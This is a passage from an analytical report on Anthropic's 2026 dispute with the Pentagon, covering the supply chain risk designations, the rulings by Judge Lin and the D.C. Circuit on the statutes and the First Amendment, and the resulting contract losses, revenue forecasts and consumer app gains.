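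Alternatively, the designation may have been meant to pressure Anthropic into signing, which is how Hegseth had presented it on 24 February. Whatever the motive, Michael's email suggests he did not believe Anthropic might sabotage military systems, because if he had, a new contract for the same model would have made little sense.

Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had written to his staff on 27 February, within hours of the two posts and the announcement of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. He called the deal's safety measures "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the issues "straight up lies". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines "with integrity". An April court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), quotes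 Amodei telling staff that the public or the media "see us as the heroes".

Amodei apologised on 5 March for the memo's tone. He said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date, and that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to. In the same statement, he described the recent talks as productive. They had covered ways to serve the Pentagon within Anthropic's two exceptions, and an orderly transition if that proved impossible. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

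Michael then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The memo leaked between his hopeful email and this denial, so the leak may have helped end the talks, but the timing alone does not prove it. The leak cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth had signed it the day before the memo became public, though the government later cited the memo in court.

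The Pentagon's chief information officer issued the removal order on the day of Amodei's apology, according to the district court (the appeals court dates it to 6 March). The order required officials to write the ban into all current and future defence contracts. On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the government's measures.

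## Which penalties the courts have allowed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under Section 4713, and a supplier must file there within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic challenged the other measures, which were the Section 3252 designation and the posts by Trump and Hegseth, before Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco.

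In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic that were before her on 26 March 2026 and struck them down on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it.

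### The rulings of March and April

Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party until the court decides the case. She stressed in the order, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the measures reached far beyond the military. For example, Trump's ban would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Lin doubted that such broad measures served the security interests the government had cited. The government appealed on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay.

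The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the risk of interfering with the military. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict.

The D.C. Circuit judges left the legal questions open and agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they called the questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent. They asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect how its models work "before or after" delivery to the Pentagon. Lin had already found that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit would base its decision largely on what the company does before delivery.

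Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the judges' views were fairly clear by the hearing on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth's decision was a spectacular overreach.

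### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

Both statutes let the defence secretary exclude a supplier only if this is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
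| What they might do it to | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Supplier's chance to respond first | The statute does not require one | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an "adversary" under Section 3252. She pointed to Hegseth's threat to requisition Claude, the contract talks that continued after the designation, and the government's later discussions about using Anthropic's Mythos model. She wrote that none of this was consistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic was an adversary that might secretly poison its model.

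Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition. The court could still rule for the Pentagon because Section 4713 does not require an adversary. Katsas, joined by Rao, needed to find only a risk that Anthropic would "manipulate" Claude so as to "deny" its function.

The D.C. Circuit gave "manipulate" and "deny" broad dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic trains each version of Claude to decline certain tasks. On this reading, the training manipulates the product's design, and a model that declines a task denies its user a function.

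The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to switch off a model the Pentagon has installed did not help its case either, because the company shapes every new version before delivery.

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She held that Anthropic fell outside the definition, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite on its case page. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, she argued, it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also inferred from the law's legislative history that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that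 the government disliked.

She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She argued that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The wording gives the majority some support. Congress passed Section 4713 eight years after the older law and wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted a broader power. Congress also would not have needed the word "maliciously" if every verb in the list already implied malice.

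The phrase "any person" settles who can pose a risk, but not what kind of act counts as one. The dictionary meaning of "manipulate" also covers far too much, because every software company skilfully arranges its product's design, and AI developers commonly train their models to decline some requests. If all of them meet the definition, a supplier's main protection is the requirement that its exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The majority applied that requirement deferentially, accepting Hegseth's wish for a clean break over a review of each contractor's use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the court's reliance on a dictionary, arguing that Congress's own wording shows it had different threats in mind.

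### Punished for criticism, or excluded for refusing a term

The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against a company for protected speech. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public statements on AI safety were protected and that the government's measures were serious enough to count as retaliation if the speech had caused them.

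The D.C. majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for restrictions on AI since its founding, yet in 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January 2026 essay called for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority concluded that Hegseth excluded the company for refusing that term, which the department considered essential to national security.

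Lin saw the same events differently. Hegseth had first threatened a designation after the dispute became public, and the ban came one day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon's position. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the department change suppliers. She also saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, except to make an example of the company.

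The timing is consistent with both accounts. Amodei refused the term and publicly criticised it in the same statement on 26 February, so the ban the next day could have been a response to either. Hegseth's post is also ambiguous, because he denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" but also demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and complained of a veto over military operations. The D.C. majority emphasised the contractual complaint and considered the insults a poor guide to whether the government had acted lawfully.

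Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence for Lin's view, because it was the formal justification for the designation and cited Anthropic's hostility in the press. But it also listed the company's insistence on its own terms, which suggests that the government had more than one motive.

When motives are mixed, the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. As Katsas stated the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required the company to show only that its speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government then had to prove that it *would* have taken the same measures anyway, not merely that it could have. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin found that it had not proved this.

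The D.C. majority's explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to Lin that the risk existed whatever the contract said. If that statement is true, the refusal cannot fully explain the exclusion. The government could answer that the refusal destroyed its trust.

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit had to consider only the Pentagon's decision to stop buying from a supplier, and a contract dispute is a natural reason for that. Lin also had to consider the wider bans, which a contract dispute explains less well. But the rulings cannot be fully reconciled, because the courts attributed different motives to Hegseth for two designations he made on the same day, largely on the basis of the same memorandum.

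### The government as a buyer

Lin also had to decide how much freedom the government has when it acts as a customer. Under the Supreme Court's *Pickering* test, a public employer may restrict its employees' speech more than the general public's if its interest in running an effective service outweighs their right to speak. Courts have extended the test to government contractors.

Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from every agency and interfered in business between private companies. The government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end a contractual relationship. Lin added that the government would have lost even if the test applied, because its measures far exceeded what a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify.

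At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. Lin's ruling addresses part of this concern because it leaves the Pentagon free to avoid such a vendor.

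### Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing it without due process. Such a claim requires both a damaged reputation and the loss of something to which the company had a legal right, a combination that lawyers call "stigma-plus".

Lin compared Anthropic to people covered by a Wisconsin law that the Supreme Court considered in 1971. The law let officials publicly name someone as an excessive drinker and forbid others to sell that person alcohol. She also cited an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The label made Hesai ineligible for certain government contracts. Similarly, Hegseth had branded Anthropic an adversary, and the company had lost the right to be considered for federal work.

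The government replied that the ban had caused no real stigma because Anthropic's revenue had grown after it. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth figures dated from after her injunction.

The government must give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away such a right, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no chance to contest the bans before Trump and Hegseth announced them. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have been valuable because Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding behind Michael's main fear, that the company might disable Claude during an operation.

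The D.C. majority accepted that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. It also held that any breach of Section 4713's notice rules was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority reasoned that since Anthropic's objections had failed then, it could not show that being unable to raise them earlier had harmed it.

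The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's timetable. The department barred contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as the company pointed out in its request for a stay. The finding of harmlessness is more plausible, because by June the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Hegseth still did not change his mind. An earlier hearing before him would probably have made no difference, but that may be partly because he had publicly called his decision "final" before he received any formal assessment of the risk.

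### What remains in force

Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic because it had no basis in Section 3252, and she found the designation itself arbitrary. The government admitted procedural errors, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures, if any, it had considered.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of a few bodies that had taken no part in the ban, such as the Social Security Administration.

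| Measure | Result | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful | Civilian agencies may use Claude but do not have to |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful | Defence contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin set it aside | No longer in effect |
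| Section 4713 exclusion | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | The Pentagon may exclude Claude, including from contractors' work on covered procurements |

The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from its systems now appears to depend on Section 4713, a 2018 law. Lin had treated the order as part of the Section 3252 designation. But the D.C. majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk under that law, whether the department or its contractors had put it there.

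A contractor might still find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to separate its Pentagon work from its other work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Claude, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Because of the exclusion that the courts have allowed, Anthropic could lose some of the private business that Hegseth had no power to forbid.

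Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", while the D.C. majority held that the First Amendment did not require it to continue a relationship it considered a security risk. Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. The litigation is therefore about the penalties imposed on Anthropic, and even a complete victory would not win back the business it gave up by keeping its restrictions.

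### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with all its active judges ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice required by Congress, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier precedents and with Lin's judgment.

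The petition was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its page. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case en banc, but the split decision and the novelty of the question improve Anthropic's chances. A rehearing would not by itself suspend the exclusion. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

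The government's April appeal in the San Francisco case concerned only the preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment has since superseded that injunction. Bot Mutiny's 13 October account of both cases mentioned no appeal against the judgment, but the government still had time to file one under the usual 60-day limit.

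## Contracts and revenue lost

While judges decided which penalties the government could impose, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, civilian agencies cut off access to Claude, government contractors looked for other models, and companies that sold nothing to the government began to wonder whether Anthropic was a safe supplier. The recorded losses are small for a company of Anthropic's size. In March 2026, the company and unnamed insiders forecast losses in the billions, but they assumed the ban would last, and Lin suspended most of it after four weeks.

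### The government's own contracts

The largest known contract was Anthropic's July 2025 deal with the Pentagon, which the company described at the time as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount at an even pace, Anthropic would have received about $60 million by the end of February 2026 and lost the remaining $140 million. This is only a rough estimate, because prototype work rarely proceeds evenly.

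By refusing, Anthropic also gave up the new deployment on GenAI.mil that the two sides had been discussing, which might have been worth more in the long run than the prototype agreement.

Outside the Pentagon, thirteen departments and agencies restricted or cut off Claude in late February and early March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block it with firewalls, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Claude.

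Most of these agencies do work that neither of Anthropic's two restrictions affected, so losing them as customers was an imposed cost. That cost was probably small at first, because agencies could get Claude for $1.

Much of this loss also proved temporary. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), citing a court filing, reported that after Lin's March injunction the administration withdrew its labels on Anthropic and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. In August, Lin overturned eight civilian agencies' final decisions to drop Anthropic's products. She found no final decision to overturn at five other agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, according to MeriTalk.

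Lin cited news reports from around April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. But Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers", so the government's renewed interest didn't necessarily bring in revenue.

### Contractors

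Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and they also use it to make products that don't contain it. A contractor that wants to remove every trace of Claude may therefore have to rework far more than the features that run on it.

The government did not dispute that, before the March injunction, defence contractors with Claude built into their systems had begun to review their reliance on it. Many were looking to stop using it. Several trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They also said that some members had to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts, with no clear guidance on what to do about work Claude had already helped to produce. The passages Lin quoted name no companies and give no sums, and the associations were arguing against the government's measures. Still, the passages show that part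 of the imposed cost fell on companies that had taken no side in the dispute.

The clearest loss of business came from outside the defence industry, when a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Neither supply chain designation covered that agency, so Trump's order to civilian agencies is the only measure that explains the switch. Lin did not specify how much of the partner's spending Anthropic lost. She also did not mention any return to Claude, although her August order came five months after she suspended the ban. A court ruling gives a contractor little reason to switch back after it has rebuilt a product around another model.

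The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length from a court declaration by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. Rao said that over the weekend after the two posts, a major investor told him the Pentagon had contacted several companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. Those companies had since become unsure whether they could keep using it. Rao also said law firms were advising Pentagon contractors that they might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. His account of the Pentagon's calls is second-hand, but it fits Lin's concern that officials could enforce Hegseth's wider ban informally.

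Rao complained that the press had added to the confusion. He cited a Yahoo article that he said mistakenly reported that Hegseth had ordered contractors not to conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the article was close to what Hegseth had posted. Rao was right that the law allowed no such order, but a purchasing manager at a defence company would have needed a lawyer to find that out, so the cautious choice was to stop buying from Anthropic.

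### Companies with no government work

More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. These customers did not necessarily cancel, and Anthropic was collecting their reactions for a lawsuit. But the count could also miss some of the damage, because a company that quietly chose another supplier would have had no reason to get in touch.

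Anthropic's executives gave firmer evidence in their declarations, which described specific deals with companies that had no link to the government. One customer paused a deal worth $15 million. Two further deals, worth $80 million, stalled over cancellation rights. These customers apparently still wanted Claude, but wanted a way out if the government acted against Anthropic again. Even if Anthropic later signed such deals, a contract the customer can easily cancel is worth less to it than one that guarantees several years of payments.

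Anthropic was more reassuring in public. Amodei wrote on 5 March that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, but four days later the company told a court that the government was causing it irreparable harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calming its customers and in persuading the judge that the harm was serious. The two statements are still compatible, because Amodei was describing whom the designation legally covered, while the executives were describing how customers behaved when they were unsure of the law or did not trust the government to follow it.

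### The finance chief's forecasts

Rao's team estimated the possible losses under two interpretations of the government's measures. Under the narrow one, customers would stop using Claude only in their Pentagon work, which would put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk.

On the broad interpretation, customers would fear that doing any business with Anthropic endangered their government contracts. Rao thought that defence contractors and others who depended financially on the Pentagon were the most likely to fear this, and that it could reduce Anthropic's revenue from them, including from their civilian work, by 50 to 100 percent. He estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

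The larger estimate already allows for the chance that many customers would not panic. For each customer, such a calculation multiplies the revenue Anthropic expected from it by the probability that it would adopt the broad interpretation and by the share of its spending that it would then cut:

expected loss = expected revenue × probability × share cut.

Suppose a contractor was due to spend $10 million in 2026, had a 60 percent chance of adopting the broad interpretation, and would cut its spending by 75 percent if it did. The expected loss is $10 million × 0.6 × 0.75 = $4.5 million. The published text of Rao's declaration gives a range for the share of spending that defence customers would cut, but not the revenue Anthropic expected from them or the probabilities it assigned, so outsiders cannot check the total.

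If the "hundreds of millions" in Rao's narrow estimate meant at least $200 million, then at least half of the revenue Anthropic had at risk came from outside its Pentagon agreement, which could bring in an average of $100 million a year. Most of that other revenue presumably came from contractors' work for the Pentagon, and it counts partly as a forgone cost and partly as an imposed one.

Anthropic used both estimates to seek an injunction, for which it had to persuade a judge that it would probably suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. That gave it a reason to present the worst plausible case. Rao also committed himself to little, since he wrote only that the measures "could" have these effects.

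The two courts that considered the harm described it differently, partly because they were assessing different measures. Lin accepted evidence that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in April, Lin had suspended all of them except the Section 4713 exclusion. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion and called the financial risk "relatively contained". Its judges agreed that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but found that the amount was "not fully clear", according to China Daily.

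The outcome was much closer to Rao's narrow scenario. The full ban was in force for only 27 days, and the exclusion that survived covers only Pentagon work. Of his two estimates, "hundreds of millions" is therefore the better guide to what Anthropic stood to lose in 2026. That may still be too high, because the Pentagon phased Claude out over several months, or too low, if many contractors also dropped Claude from their private work.

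### The size of the loss relative to revenue

Around the time it submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus, Anthropic reported that its revenue run rate had risen from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion, according to Particle News. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the February run rate.

The next table does the same for the other sums. Several of the estimates are vague, so it uses $500 million for "hundreds of millions" and $3 billion for "multiple billions". In March, unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic "tens of billions" of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. The table includes this forecast as $20 billion spread over five years.

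| Loss or forecast | Amount per year | Share of $14 billion | Share of $47 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| The three stalled private deals, if all lost and all due in one year | $95 million | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Rao's narrow estimate | $500 million | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Rao's broad estimate | $3 billion | 21% | 6.4% |
| Axios's insiders | $4 billion | 29% | 8.5% |

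The $14 billion column shows the size of the threat when Anthropic had to decide whether to sign. Giving up the Pentagon agreement was affordable, but losing a fifth of its revenue would have done serious damage. The company was also far less established than its run rate suggests. Rao told the court that it had earned a little over $5 billion in total since it began selling its models, so a $3 billion loss would have equalled more than half of that.

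By about June, the same $3 billion would have seemed much easier to absorb. If the run rate had stayed at $47 billion, Anthropic would have earned about $27 billion in revenue in the last seven months of 2026. Its growth makes each known loss a smaller part of the business, though it does not prove that Anthropic lost nothing.

Rao also feared losing investors. Anthropic had spent more than $10 billion on training and running its models and had raised more than $60 billion from outside, because its sales could not pay for the computing it needed. He warned that losing customers could drive away investors, and that trouble raising money could then drive away more customers. Anthropic might then be unable to train its next models, and the damage would be almost impossible to reverse.

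Anthropic still raised $65 billion in a single funding round, at a valuation of about $965 billion, shortly before submitting the draft prospectus. The round shows that a month of the ban, followed by continued exclusion from the Pentagon, did not scare investors off. It doesn't show how they would have reacted to a lasting ban, because Lin's injunction had already removed much of the danger.

In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic said it had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic was arguing that it was patriotic, and it published no accounts to support the figure. Nobody punished it for this earlier restriction, but if the figure is right, the restriction cost about as much as Rao's narrow estimate for the Pentagon dispute.

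### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its planned sale of shares on the stock market, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result of Trump's order and the supply chain designation, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters saw the prospectus at the start of October, and the company filed it publicly on 26 October 2026. Reuters reported no figure for business already lost.

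The word "may" suggests that, by October, Anthropic did not regard its losses from the dispute as material, because a company that describes a loss as possible when it already knows the loss is material risks misleading its investors. However, a loss of a few hundred million dollars might not be material for a company with a run rate of $47 billion. The warning is also weak evidence that larger losses were coming, because lawyers draft this part of a prospectus to cover almost anything that could go wrong.

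*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a further warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. At least two of these had already happened in March, when one customer paused its deal and two more deals were held up over cancellation rights. Anthropic also told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended. Reuters links the same warning to the export restrictions that the government briefly imposed on two Anthropic models in June, so the warning may not have been only about the Pentagon.

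Anthropic's shareholders will have little power to reverse a costly refusal, such as its decision not to sign the Pentagon's terms. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust will generally choose most of the board.

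### How far the Pentagon has replaced Claude

In mid-June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began. Fortune (2026) reported that the department would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Hegseth had said the day before that the department kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months earlier, but the announced figure means that up to a third of its AI workflows still ran on Anthropic's models.

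Michael gave a similar figure that month, saying that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic-based infrastructure to rival suppliers. He said it was deploying OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks with minimal disruption. The two figures may not be comparable, since his describes infrastructure and the other counts workflows. MeriTalk was still citing the June figure at the end of August. It also reported that defence agencies and contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software, about four weeks after the 180 days in the original removal order would have ended. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion four days before that deadline.

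The change's effect on the Pentagon is harder to estimate. Axios reported in March that Claude was being used extensively in the war with Iran. Insiders it cited called Claude "vastly better for warfare" than any rival and thought that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close. If they were right, the department had to choose between a weaker tool and continued dependence on a supplier it had called a security risk. Its phase-out of up to six months suggests that it accepted both to some degree.

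Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. Axios's sources were promoting a compromise, so it helped them to stress how much both parties had to lose. Michael had negotiated the split and would not have wanted to admit that it had weakened the military. Both accounts could also have been accurate when they were given, because rival models had three months to improve between March and June. The Pentagon did gain from the change, since it would no longer depend on a single supplier, but it could have achieved that without the expense of removing Claude.

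For Anthropic, the speed of the replacement matters more than its price. Anthropic would have to compete to win back each workflow that the Pentagon rebuilds on another model, even if the full D.C. Circuit overturned the exclusion. The loss of military revenue is therefore likely to last longer than the legal measures that caused part of it.

### Companies that build on Claude

The dispute also created a risk for software companies whose products depend on Claude. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude for the AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. In a May 2026 regulatory filing, it warned investors that its government sales could suffer if Anthropic remained a "supply chain risk" and Figma could not find a suitable replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) treated the filing as a sign that the dispute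 had become a financial threat to other businesses.

Figma was describing a possible loss at a time when Lin's injunction protected most civilian sales. But its warning shows how a penalty aimed at one developer can affect companies that never negotiated with the Pentagon and may have no opinion on autonomous weapons. A company in Figma's position can protect itself by designing its products to run on several models. Anthropic might keep all of that company's business for now and still be worse off, because the customer could leave more easily if the government or a cheaper rival gave it a reason.

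## Market share and the customers gained

Some businesses were looking for ways to depend less on Claude, but Anthropic said consumers were signing up for it in record numbers. The company's revenue and valuation also rose steeply in the months after it refused the Pentagon's terms, so it clearly kept its place in the market despite the refusal. It is much harder to tell whether refusing gained it more business than it lost, because Claude was already growing very fast when the dispute came to a head.

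### The surge in late February

Anthropic published its refusal on Thursday 26 February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal late on Friday. On Saturday Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, overtaking ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported the change the next day and called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

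Most of the detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app downloads and use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), Sensor Tower's account of that weekend, reports that Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and a further 51 percent on Saturday. Claude had ranked 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and was apparently in the twenties by 22 February, so it had climbed about a hundred places before Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February, though the last twenty places are the hardest to climb.

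Lee reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number. The daily number of Americans using the app was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier, so the rise does not mean that a large share of users left. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17 percent lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, but people probably use ChatGPT more on working days.

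Claude's percentage gains look large partly because it started from a small base. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 6 percent of US adults ever used Claude, against 44 percent for ChatGPT, in a survey that ended three days before the refusal.

An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by the local news site KQ2, that sign-ups had hit "an all time record" as the dispute intensified, but gave no number. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60 percent and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but both figures were measured from the start of the year. Anthropic had also just made switching easier. On the Friday it launched a tool for importing a user's history from other chatbots, and on the Monday it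 gave free users a memory feature that had previously required payment.

Claude's lead in downloads was short. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower report (Huang, 2026), found that Claude had more daily US downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. The first of those days is doubtful, since Lee had dated Claude's first lead to 2 March. ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's chart by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). The digest put Claude's peak at about a million downloads a day and ChatGPT's total at 55 million a month, which is a little under two million a day. Claude's peak was therefore about half of ChatGPT's usual rate. The digest dismissed the peak as thin, but it was comparing Claude's daily figure with ChatGPT's monthly one.

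The backlash against ChatGPT lasted longer. Huang found that US uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times their usual level. ChatGPT kept growing worldwide despite the boycott and reached a billion monthly mobile users in May.

Many of these users were reacting as much to OpenAI's deal as to Anthropic's refusal. They spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some accused OpenAI of opportunism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position before signing the deal. Anthropic's gain therefore depended partly on its main rival signing publicly within a day or so. A developer that refused terms its rivals had quietly accepted months earlier could expect to gain fewer customers.

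### How many users stayed

The analytics company Apptopia tracks what share of the Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day use each one. Its monthly briefs, beginning with *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), show Claude's share rising well after the app lost its chart position.

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
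| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

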